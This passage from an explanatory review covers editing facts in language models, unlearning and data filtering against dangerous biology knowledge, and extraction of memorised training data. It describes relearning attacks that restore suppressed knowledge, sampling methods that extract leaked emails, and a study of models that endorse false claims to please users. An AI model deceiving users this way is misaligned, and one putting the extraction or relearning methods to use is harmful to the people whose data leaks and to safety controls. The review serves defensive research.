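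Two practices in the earlier tests explain most of the gap. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct answer token by token and checks only the model's next prediction. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" even if it would have begun with another name. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever follows. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8b, ROME's success rate was 78.3% when the output was cut off this way and 55.6% when the model generated text until it produced its own stopping point.

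The scoring rule can even reverse a ranking of editing methods. Pohl and colleagues compared four methods on CounterFact in GPT-J. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, came first when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, but last when each token of the new answer had to be the most probable one.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 sequential edits to the same model. They report an average reliability of 9.3% across all methods except FT-M, which reached 40.5%. The 9.3% seems to include FT-M, because the other methods' scores in their results average only about 3%. Locality fell to 21.3%, so the edits damaged most of the unrelated answers too. GRACE was an exception because it keeps its edits in a separate module, but it hardly ever gave the new answers.

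Later edits also undid earlier ones. When the researchers used MEMIT to insert 100 facts in five batches of 20, the first batch worked well at first but declined sharply as later batches were added. ROME's formula suggests one reason for this kind of damage. Every edit slightly changes the output for every similar key, and these changes can add up to a large one over a thousand edits.

Two methods from 2026 work much better over long series of edits. KLOD, by Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), fine-tunes a single table of MLP weights but stops strengthening the new answer once its probability reaches a chosen threshold, usually 0.85. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other answers. If "French" was the most probable answer for Darrieux before the edit, it should be the second most probable afterwards, behind "English".

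ROME's key does not depend on the question, and ALOE, by Li, Xu and Xu (2026), addresses this problem. It gives each edit a gate inside the MLP and trains it to open for the edited question and its paraphrases but stay shut for other questions about the same subject.

| Method and dataset | Number of edits | Reliability (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE, three datasets | 839 to 1,301 | 95.5–99.9 | 21.7–47.2 | 98.1–100 |
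| KLOD, CounterFact | 3,000 | 99.6–99.7 | 47.4–68.1 | 29.5–44.8 |
| KLOD, ZsRE | 3,000 | 99.9 | 86.9–87.9 | 78.5–86.5 |

The ranges cover three models for ALOE and two for KLOD. KLOD's figures come from tests with teacher forcing, though Jeong and colleagues report similar behaviour without it. KLOD's locality is much higher on ZsRE, a dataset of simple factual questions, than on CounterFact. ZsRE's locality tests use unrelated questions, while CounterFact's use questions about similar subjects, which an edit is most likely to affect by mistake.

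ALOE edits generalise poorly. On CounterFact, ALOE's gates opened to an average of 0.860 (where 1 is fully open) for the original questions but only 0.057 for paraphrases. An edited model might say "English" when asked for Darrieux's mother tongue but still say "French" when asked what she spoke as a child. Raising KLOD's threshold can improve its generalisation but reduce locality. On CounterFact in a Llama model, raising it from 0.85 to nearly 1 increased generalisation from 47.4% to 62.4% and cut locality from 44.8% to 19.5%.

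The collapse after 1,000 edits was thus a fault of particular methods. Jeong and colleagues report reliability of about 90% on ZsRE even after 150,000 edits. Researchers have had more trouble making an edit cover every way of asking about one fact without affecting neighbouring facts.

### A changed association or a changed belief

An edit that survives paraphrasing may still only have linked a name to a word. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with negation. After the Darrieux edit, they prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the model had stored the new fact, it should complete the sentence with any language except "English".

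The researchers made 2,000 edits per dataset with nine recent methods. On three of the four datasets, the edited Llama-3-8B models completed the negated sentence with the new answer between 52% and 89% of the time. They also edited with the negated sentence itself, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then asked the ordinary question. On the same three datasets, the models gave the answer the edit had denied between 67% and 92% of the time.

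The way these methods write a fact helps explain this. The word "not" comes after the name, and this kind of model can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones. The key at "Darrieux" is therefore identical in the plain and negated sentences, and the MLP adds the same push towards "English" in both. Only later layers could use "not" to reverse it, and the edit doesn't train them to do so because it optimises only for producing "English".

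Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that all nine methods fail completely on all four datasets. On the fourth, Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to the negated question only 4% to 8% of the time. The main results also cover only edited models. An unedited model might well continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", since people often deny what others would expect. Without results from unedited models, the test can't distinguish a shallow edit from a general weakness with negation.

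A second test avoids the problem by having the edited models judge whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" are true or false. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, MEMIT's edits to CounterFact facts produced the new answer 93.4% of the time in the ordinary test, but the model judged the corresponding statements true only 37.3% of the time. The other eight methods did no better, and random guessing would score about 50%. Damage from the 2,000 edits may explain some of the shortfall, but scores below chance suggest that many verdicts still depended on the old fact.

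A model in this state is more likely to say "English" after Darrieux's name, but its other uses of the fact don't change. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use *belief depth* to mean, among other things, how far an implanted fact carries over to related contexts. They found that editing the weights directly fails to implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on many generated documents that assume the new fact often succeeds, though less well when the fact contradicts basic knowledge of the world. Changing a belief therefore seems possible, but it takes more than replacing the value stored under a single key.

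The high reliability and locality of ALOE and KLOD don't resolve this objection, because neither measure requires the model to reason with the new fact.

### Facts that should change together

A change to one fact often requires changes to others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these ripple effects and test them with a set of 5,000 edits, RippleEdits. Some of their questions check that the right facts stay put. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for example, he should keep his mother and his existing sister. Others check that the right facts change:

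- Logical generalisation: Prince must become the new brother's sibling.
- Facts about the new object: Darrieux's mother tongue should now belong to the Germanic family of languages and no longer to the Romance family.
- Facts that lead to the subject: if a question refers to Darrieux only as the star of the 1953 film *Madame de…*, the star's mother tongue should be English.
- Other names: the edit to Prince should also hold for his full name.

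Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often changed the target fact but did poorly on most of these questions. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. The methods scored 19% to 26% on logical generalisation and 26% to 50% on facts about the new object. All three scored zero on questions that lead to the subject by another route.

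That zero fits how the edit works. The model produces the key for Darrieux when it processes her name, which a question about the star of *Madame de…* doesn't contain. The model won't use the new value unless it internally produces something very close to that key at the right layer.

Putting the new fact in the prompt works better than editing it into the weights with ROME. Pan and colleagues measured logical generalisation at 14.8% for unedited GPT-J, 16.1% after ROME edits, and 59.0% for a method that places the fact in the prompt. This comparison is the supply test from the previous section. The model can often draw the inference when the fact is in the prompt, so its failure after a ROME edit comes only partly from an inability to reason, and also from the edit giving it almost nothing to reason from.

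An edit can also change related facts that should stay the same. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights and found that this happened especially when the edit targeted a broad concept. It also found that unlearning mostly failed to carry over to related facts.

Sometimes it isn't clear which related facts should change along with the edited one. If Darrieux's mother tongue were English, she might have been born in England, or she might have grown up in Bordeaux with English parents, and the edit doesn't settle which. When a model learns a fact in ordinary training, the surrounding text usually resolves such questions, which is one reason an isolated edit is a poor substitute.

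### The failures that editing suits

A developer can change one of a language model's answers with little effect on most others, but the facts stored in the model are less separate than entries in a database. Editing therefore suits a small number of wrong or outdated facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive after a new one is appointed. It works best when users will name the subject directly and little else depends on the answer. The developer should still test paraphrases, other questions about the same subject and true-or-false questions, with the model answering freely.

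For a long series of updates, it may be better not to change the weights. Jung and colleagues built a method that stores new facts outside the model, adds the relevant ones to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer. On data from RippleEdits, it scored above 96% on reliability, generalisation and locality. AlphaEdit, a strong method that changes the weights, matched it on reliability but scored 48% on generalisation and 29% on locality.

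Editing is much less useful against a general habit. ROME needs a subject to supply its key and an object to write as the new value, and a tendency to guess has neither. *CounterMoral* (2026) describes an attempt to apply ROME to moral judgements, taking the key from the last token of a phrase that describes an action. Each edit still targets the judgement of a particular action, so a model that excuses dishonesty in general would need a separate edit for every dishonest act a user might describe.

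Correcting Maria Edgeworth's birthplace would not stop a model from inventing birthplaces for other people. Meng and colleagues noticed that their own edited models still made up plausible facts.

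## Removing dangerous knowledge by filtering, unlearning or refusal

Knowledge editing overwrites an old answer with a new one, but dangerous knowledge has no such replacement and usually spans a whole subject. Developers can keep it out of the training data, try to remove it from the finished model, or train the model not to share it.

A model may not give a dangerous answer for any of three reasons. It may never have learned the content, it may have learned the content but no longer produce it under ordinary conditions (suppression), or it may be able to produce the content but decline to (refusal).

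| State | Usual way of getting there | Reply to a direct question | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Data filtering | A guess or a wrong answer | Stored content |
| Suppressed | Unlearning | A wrong or garbled answer | Access to stored content |
| Declined | Refusal training | "I can't help with that" | Inference behaviour |

Unlearning aims for the first state, a model that behaves as if it had never seen the text, but it usually only suppresses the knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe a state between suppression and true forgetting, in which the model's internal traces are partly weakened. They conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

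You can't tell whether a fact is suppressed or missing by asking the model directly, because it answers wrongly in both cases. Training the model a little further reveals more, because content that returns was probably there all along.

Researchers rarely run these tests on dangerous material. Many use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to dangerous ones, with separate parts for biology and cybersecurity. Others test on harmless content such as medicine, the Harry Potter books or the Spanish language.

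### What refusal training and unlearning change

Refusal training uses ordinary post-training methods to give the model a general tendency to decline harmful requests, and it leaves the stored content largely unchanged. Du and colleagues (2025), cited in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026), compared models before and after post-training. They found that post-training had greatly changed the internal directions linked to refusal but had hardly moved the places where the models stored facts.

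Unlearning starts with a trained model and two collections of text: a forget set, which contains the knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set of ordinary text on which its behaviour should not change. Most methods train on both sets at once and differ mainly in how they use the forget set.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. If π(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, pretraining lowers −log π(x), while gradient ascent lowers log π(x) for the texts in the forget set. Since log π(x) has no lower limit, gradient ascent can keep lowering it indefinitely, and running it for too long can damage the rest of the model.

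Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as answers that somebody rejected. It minimises

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x)))

where π₀(x) is the probability under the original model, β is a setting, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). To compare it with gradient ascent, let r = π(x)/π₀(x). Differentiating shows that NPO pushes log π(x) down with a strength of 2r^β/(1 + r^β), while gradient ascent always pushes with a strength of 1. With β = 1, both start at 1. Once the text is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, NPO's push has fallen to 0.18, so the method slows down as it succeeds.

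Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. For every token in the forget set, it minimises

‖h − c·u‖²

where h is the activation in a chosen layer, u is a random direction fixed in advance, and c sets its size. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the subject comes up. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. Circuit breaking is similar, but it turns the activations on harmful text at right angles to what they used to be.

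These objectives all reward changing the model's outputs or activations on the forget set. They don't measure whether the information is still in the weights, so a model can satisfy them by suppressing the information without removing it.

### Signs that the content is still there

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that separates recovering old knowledge from learning it again. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe and use the same test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Researchers divide the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. They unlearn both parts, retrain the model on the first, and ask it about the second. The retraining text doesn't contain the answers to those questions, so if the model can answer them again, the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Deeb and Roger found that retraining recovered about 88% of the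 original accuracy, even with the best unlearning methods of the time.

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) made two open 7-billion-weight models unlearn ten well-known concepts each, then restored one component at a time from the original model. If unlearning had erased the facts from each MLP's second table of weights, which turns keys into outputs, restoring those tables might bring some of the facts back.

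The researchers scored each restoration from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (a return to the original model's logits). Restoring the second tables scored below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the keys and the attention outputs together scored above 0.9 in the best case. The unlearned model's own tables therefore gave almost the original answers when given the original keys, so unlearning had evidently not wiped the tables.

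The test makes high scores easier to reach, because keys and attention outputs are activations. Copying them from the original model also copies some of what that model had already computed about the answer. This applies especially to the last two or three layers, where restoring the keys alone scored 0.8 or more.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten answers came back after retraining on similarly phrased text about other people and things, which couldn't have contained those answers. Text about the forgotten subjects in a different format did not restore them. This is hard to explain if unlearning had removed facts about particular subjects. It fits a model that had learned to stop giving a certain form of answer, which is closer to a change in inference behaviour.

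How a model learned a fact also affects how well it can unlearn it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the biographies of invented people and then tried to remove selected facts. Facts learned in several paraphrases were harder to remove than facts learned in one wording. Facts that shared a passage with others the model was supposed to keep were harder still to separate, although putting each fact in its own sentence helped. Real web pages also mix harmless and unwanted facts.

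The target can also be too broad. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small models on made-up facts. They could change a few facts, but found it difficult to make a model forget an entire relation without severely damaging everything else.

### Unlearning that lasts longer

Work published in 2026 has made unlearning more durable. Xiao and colleagues first asked why it comes undone so easily. Activations on the forget set vary mostly along a few main directions, which many texts share. Ordinary unlearning moves the activations mainly along those directions, and further training on similar text soon moves them back. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that further training reverses along a direction is roughly

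1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is how much activations vary along that direction, T is the number of further training steps, and c is a constant. Suppose that after a certain number of steps, training has reversed 90% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a tenth of the variance, the same number of steps would reverse only about 21%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the main directions before computing the unlearning objective, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, using Deeb and Roger's design. Guessing would score about 25% on these questions.

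| Version of the model | After unlearning (%) | After further training (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 (no unlearning) | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with the new method | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| Best combination | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

RMU lost 28.9 points and regained 25.9 of them, or about 90%. The best combination regained 18% of the points it lost and did much less harm to general knowledge. The new method accounts for only part of this improvement, because adding it to plain RMU made almost no difference. The best combination also uses an earlier technique that removes the main directions from each weight update, and a different objective that acts on the outputs of MLPs.

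Other groups report similar gains. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model that had unlearned biology questions with NPO went from 26% to 51% correct after three passes through the retraining data. The paper's own method prevented this recovery. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes the rule that turns an objective into weight updates. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten text, the rest was harder to extract than with the usual rule. When the new rule was used with NPO, extraction stayed close to the level of a model that had never trained on the forgotten text.

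These results depend on how hard the researchers tried to undo the unlearning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that some well-known unlearning methods slowed relearning under certain training settings, but none of the methods tested prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of settings. A figure such as 31.6% therefore reflects one amount and kind of further training, and stronger training might raise it.

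### Training a model that never saw the text

Data filtering removes dangerous text before training, so the text a filter catches cannot remain in the weights. The most thorough published test is *Deep Ignorance*, for which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. The others had the same design and amount of training, but their data excluded most of the text related to biological threats.

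The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list and kept documents containing fewer than two of them, which cleared more than 90% of the data with very little computation. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then classified the remaining documents by whether they were about the unwanted subject. The stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document containing two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used both stages in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The second stage took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

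Filters of this kind discard a lot of harmless text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier at 44% when it catches 98% of the unwanted documents, which means 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. The filtered models still matched the unfiltered model on general tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology.

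The missing knowledge was hard to measure because a model could seem to know the subject when it had only learned how people write multiple-choice questions. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and its choice is the answer to which it gives the highest probability after the question. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

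Circuit breaking at first did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Judged by whether the removal lasted, circuit breaking had hidden content that was still in the model, whereas filtering had prevented the model from learning it.

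The 10,000 steps of further training that the filtered models withstood used about 305 million tokens of text on the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is not a large amount in absolute terms. They expect the shortage of suitable expert text to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computation.

The supply test showed that filtered models can still use the removed content when it is in the prompt. Circuit breaking can prevent this because it disrupts the processing of the whole subject. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and models with circuit breaking did badly on them even with the abstract in the prompt. A model with both safeguards therefore resisted attacks better than a model with either one, though no combination withstood further training and supplied text together.

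This limit can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect the filtered model to a database of the removed material for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and give everyone else the filtered model alone.

They also tried to misinform models, rather than just leave them ignorant, by training them on false versions of the removed documents. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the test questions, possibly because even false text teaches a model the subject's vocabulary and helps it guess.

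### Filtering single tokens and reserving weights

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a long, harmless page may contain one unwanted paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and aimed to remove it while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology.

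The experiments tested two versions of token filtering. In the first, the medical tokens stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

Rathi and Radford measure a filter's strength by how little computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computation when a placeholder replaced the medical tokens, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect in larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

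A filter can only remove what its classifier recognises, and labels are never perfect. Shilov and colleagues describe a method, selective gradient masking, that tolerates some mistakes. Before training, they reserve a small share of the attention heads and MLP neurons for the unwanted subject, and then treat documents in different ways:

- Documents that clearly belong to the subject change only the reserved weights.
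- Some documents that are clearly harmless run with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to do without them.
- All other documents train the whole model as usual.

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero. The work on causal tracing suggests that ordinary training doesn't store each fact in its own separate place, but this method reserves a place for the unwanted content in advance. It also helps with unwanted documents that nobody has labelled, because training on them tends to change the reserved weights anyway. In a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, the method removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did when some of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

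Shilov and colleagues then removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. They measured how many tokens of further training on biology brought the model back to the level of an ordinary one. It took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 million or 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was, and 92 million after gradient masking. Gradient masking needed about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

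Filtering is not necessarily permanent, even if it resists 10,000 training steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Filtering out one broad class of proteins made the models worse at that class, left most of their other abilities intact, and had more effect in larger models. But further training on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computation cost less than 80 dollars even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. Filtering alone therefore gives little protection where the removed data are easy to get.

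### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has a worse record with toxic language. In 2025, Maini and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*) and Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*) trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, then gave them ordinary safety training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, these models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful output than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

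That explanation can't be right for every kind of content, since ignorance of biological threats made O'Brien and colleagues' models safer. They proposed a narrower hypothesis, that filtering would give lasting protection against knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. It would not give lasting protection against propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without any precise information.

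Rathi and Radford's results fit the first half of the hypothesis. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and these models generalised the refusals to new questions better than unfiltered models did. A model evidently doesn't need to know medicine to recognise a medical question. An unfamiliar subject may even be easier to tell apart from other subjects.

The same experiments suggest that researchers can remove content even when it is spread across many documents. Medicine is a large subject found all over the web, and Spanish was a whole language within the children's stories, yet they could remove both. Whether a classifier can recognise the relevant text seems to matter more than how many documents contain it. Spanish is easy to recognise, but hostility is harder because it has no clear boundary with sarcasm, argument and fiction.

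The second half of the hypothesis also needs qualifying. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which filtering made models less toxic in normal use, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a few examples in the prompt could bring the toxicity back in Maini and colleagues' filtered models. A short prompt can demonstrate an insulting tone but can't convey a whole field of biology. The contrast between knowledge and propensities may therefore depend more on how much information a model needs to show the failure than on a difference in kind.

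Unlearning research does find differences inside the model. When Atil and colleagues applied their objective for dangerous knowledge, a variant of RMU, to toxicity, it reduced toxic output by only 2% to 3%. They then trained simple classifiers to find the direction that marks toxic text in each layer. This direction changed considerably between layers, so acting on a single layer missed most of it. An objective that acted on nine layers at once reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%, depending on the model.

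A propensity may still be removable. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, note that methods such as NPO make toxic output less likely but leave toxic features in the activations. Their method trains a second network to distinguish toxic from harmless continuations by their activations, and trains the language model to produce activations that the second network can't tell apart. In tests on models with up to about 2 billion weights, this method reduced toxicity more than the alternatives did, and further training undid less of the improvement. If it also works in large models, propensities will be a weaker exception than the hypothesis implies.

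Deception is harder to remove because it depends on the situation. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two reasoning models with 32 billion weights. The models answered correctly when asked neutrally, but often endorsed a false claim when instructed to please the user. The model needs to keep the fact, so there is no content to delete. Tang and Khanna instead collected questions on which a model's answer changed with the instructions, and trained the model to identify the pressure and still answer truthfully.

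Deceptive answers to new questions fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in one model and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the other. Ten steps of training on deceptive examples mostly reversed these drops, raising the rates from 2.9% to 59.3% and from 6.8% to 78.6% on a cruder automatic measure.

Ten steps of training might have taught the models to deceive from scratch, so Tang and Khanna gave the original models similar training for comparison. The original models began to give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had not done so before, so most of the returning deception had probably survived the unlearning. Suppressed facts and suppressed behaviour both recover quickly, so fast recovery can't be used to tell them apart.

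The experiment also shows why a method designed for content can do harm when applied to a behaviour. A simpler version trained the models to answer under pressure exactly as they would without it. This removed the deception equally well, but the models began to ignore instructions in general. When asked to keep 30 harmless secrets, such as a surprise party, they kept 2, compared with 27 and 28 before.

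None of these studies filtered both knowledge and a propensity out of the same training data and compared how much further training it took to bring each one back. Until one does, the hypothesis is a reasonable guide to what to try first. It explains the failures with toxicity fairly well, but the dividing line is probably not between facts and tendencies.

### Facts that follow from what remains

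Even a perfect filter removes only explicit statements of a fact, and a capable model might still infer the fact from others it knows. Suppose a developer deletes every statement that Richard Perry, an invented person in Wu and colleagues' data, is Reid's father. If the model still knows that Richard is Reed's father and that Reed and Reid are full brothers, it could deduce that Richard is also Reid's father.

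Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that language models can draw such conclusions during training. They fine-tuned a model only on the distances from known cities to a city labelled with a code number instead of its name. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning, even though no single document contained the answer. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

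Rathi and Radford cite this work as a reason to be cautious about the version of their filter that leaves medical tokens visible as context. The model never learns to predict those tokens, but it might still learn something about what they mean.

Unlearning faces the same difficulty. According to Iofinova and Alistarh, an earlier study of deeply linked facts found that unlearning methods either left the implied facts in place or erased unrelated ones. The remaining facts that imply the deleted one are usually worth keeping.

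Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model further on permitted data alone, and it recovered part of the ability it had lost to filtering. It still did worse than an unfiltered model with the same extra training. When the researchers filtered out only some groups of proteins, the models got worse mostly on those groups, even though they had seen many related proteins. Models of these sizes therefore depended heavily on direct examples.

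The filtering results may not hold for stronger models. The largest models trained on filtered data in these studies have less than 2% as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs early to save computation. Good scores at that size are weak evidence that filtering would work on a model that can reason at length from general science.

A conclusion that a model reaches in this way isn't stored content in the sense used here, because it doesn't come from any particular text. There is no document to filter out, and a forget set would have to include the general knowledge that leads to the conclusion. The developer can remove some of that knowledge, or keep it and rely on refusal and on monitoring what the model writes.

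## Memorised text and leaked personal data

The clearest example of a failure in stored content seems to be a model leaking personal data it has memorised, such as a stranger's phone number. Unlike a dangerous procedure, which a capable model might work out from general science, a phone number can't be deduced. If a model prints the right number, and neither the prompt nor a search result contains it, the number was almost certainly in its training data. Researchers disagree about how many apparent leaks are memorised, and many privacy failures don't involve memorised text.

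### Memorised and extractable text

A text is memorised if the model gives it an unusually high probability because it, or a near copy, was in the training data. It is extractable if the model also outputs it within a realistic number of tries. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* because a model can memorise far more text than anyone could extract from it.

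The probability that a model writes a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every term also depends on the prompt. Researchers usually take 100 tokens of training text, use the first 50 as the prompt, and calculate how likely the model is to produce the other 50. If the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.98, the probability of producing all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. At 0.9 per token it is 0.005, and at 0.5 it is below one in a quadrillion.

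The formula used earlier for lucky guesses, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a passage appears at least once in *n* tries. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turn it round to find how many tries a person needs for a chosen chance of success, *q*:

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

If a passage has a probability of 0.01 per try, the person needs 459 tries for a 99% chance of success. If the probability is 0.36, they need only 11.

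A program can make several hundred tries in minutes. Hayes and colleagues also point out that people can often check sensitive data by other means. For example, someone who gets 459 different phone numbers from a model can find the right one by calling them.

### How decoding changes leakage

Most published leakage rates come from greedy decoding, which gives only one answer per prompt. Hayes and colleagues show how this method can miss a memorised passage. In one example from Pythia 12B, an open model, the correct token was the most probable one for the first 36 tokens but the second most probable at the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the most probable token there and never returned to the original text. When the researchers sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

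They then tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. The version with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3% of the passages with greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, the same model, its weights unchanged, reproduced up to 9.04%. For the 12-billion version, the two figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

Sampling can also reduce leakage. When the researchers counted only passages with a 99.9% chance of appearing, sampling from the smaller model took about 169 tries to match the greedy rate, and with fewer than ten tries it leaked almost nothing. An ordinary user who asks once is therefore less likely to extract memorised text under sampling than under greedy decoding, while an attacker who asks many times can extract more.

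Exact matching misses some leaks too. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B writes word for word about one time in seven, while three nearly identical versions together account for at least 36% of its answers. Near matches matter more for copyright than for most personal data, because a slightly altered paragraph is still recognisably Fitzgerald's, but a phone number with one wrong digit is no longer that person's number.

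The effect of decoding is larger still in diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and can fill in several at once. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, fine-tuned one such model, LLaDA-8B, on the Enron emails and had it complete 3,000 email addresses. When the model filled all the blanks in one step, 9 addresses had at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 tries, compared with 179 when it filled one token per step. Filling one at a time lets each new token depend on the correct ones already there. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) also reports more leakage with more steps, but finds that temperature has only a small effect.

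A company can therefore reduce leakage by changing its decoding settings, without removing anything from the model, but anyone who has the weights can choose other settings.

### When a match shows memorisation

A model can output a training text without having memorised it. In the simplest case, the user puts the text in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also examined a published method of searching for a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. The method worked equally well for a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

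They therefore propose a matched comparison:

1. Choose training passages to test, and similar passages that the model cannot have seen.
2. Measure the probability of both in exactly the same way.
3. Decide how many false positives are acceptable, and set a threshold that the unseen passages exceed no more often than that.
4. Count a training passage as memorised only if its probability is above the threshold.

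This is the carry-over test with unseen passages instead of the invented novelists. If the model completes unseen passages as well as seen ones, its success comes from copying the prompt or from general skill at predicting text.

The researchers applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public. They tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training and 5,000 from entries written afterwards. With greedy decoding, the model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. With 50-token completions, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so nearly all of the apparent extractions were real. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training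 data.

The researchers compared each book with a newer one by the same author. They first had to remove some passages from the newer books. The one paired with *The Hunger Games*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which was surely in the training data. They then used the probability of the most probable remaining passage as the threshold for the older book. In Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

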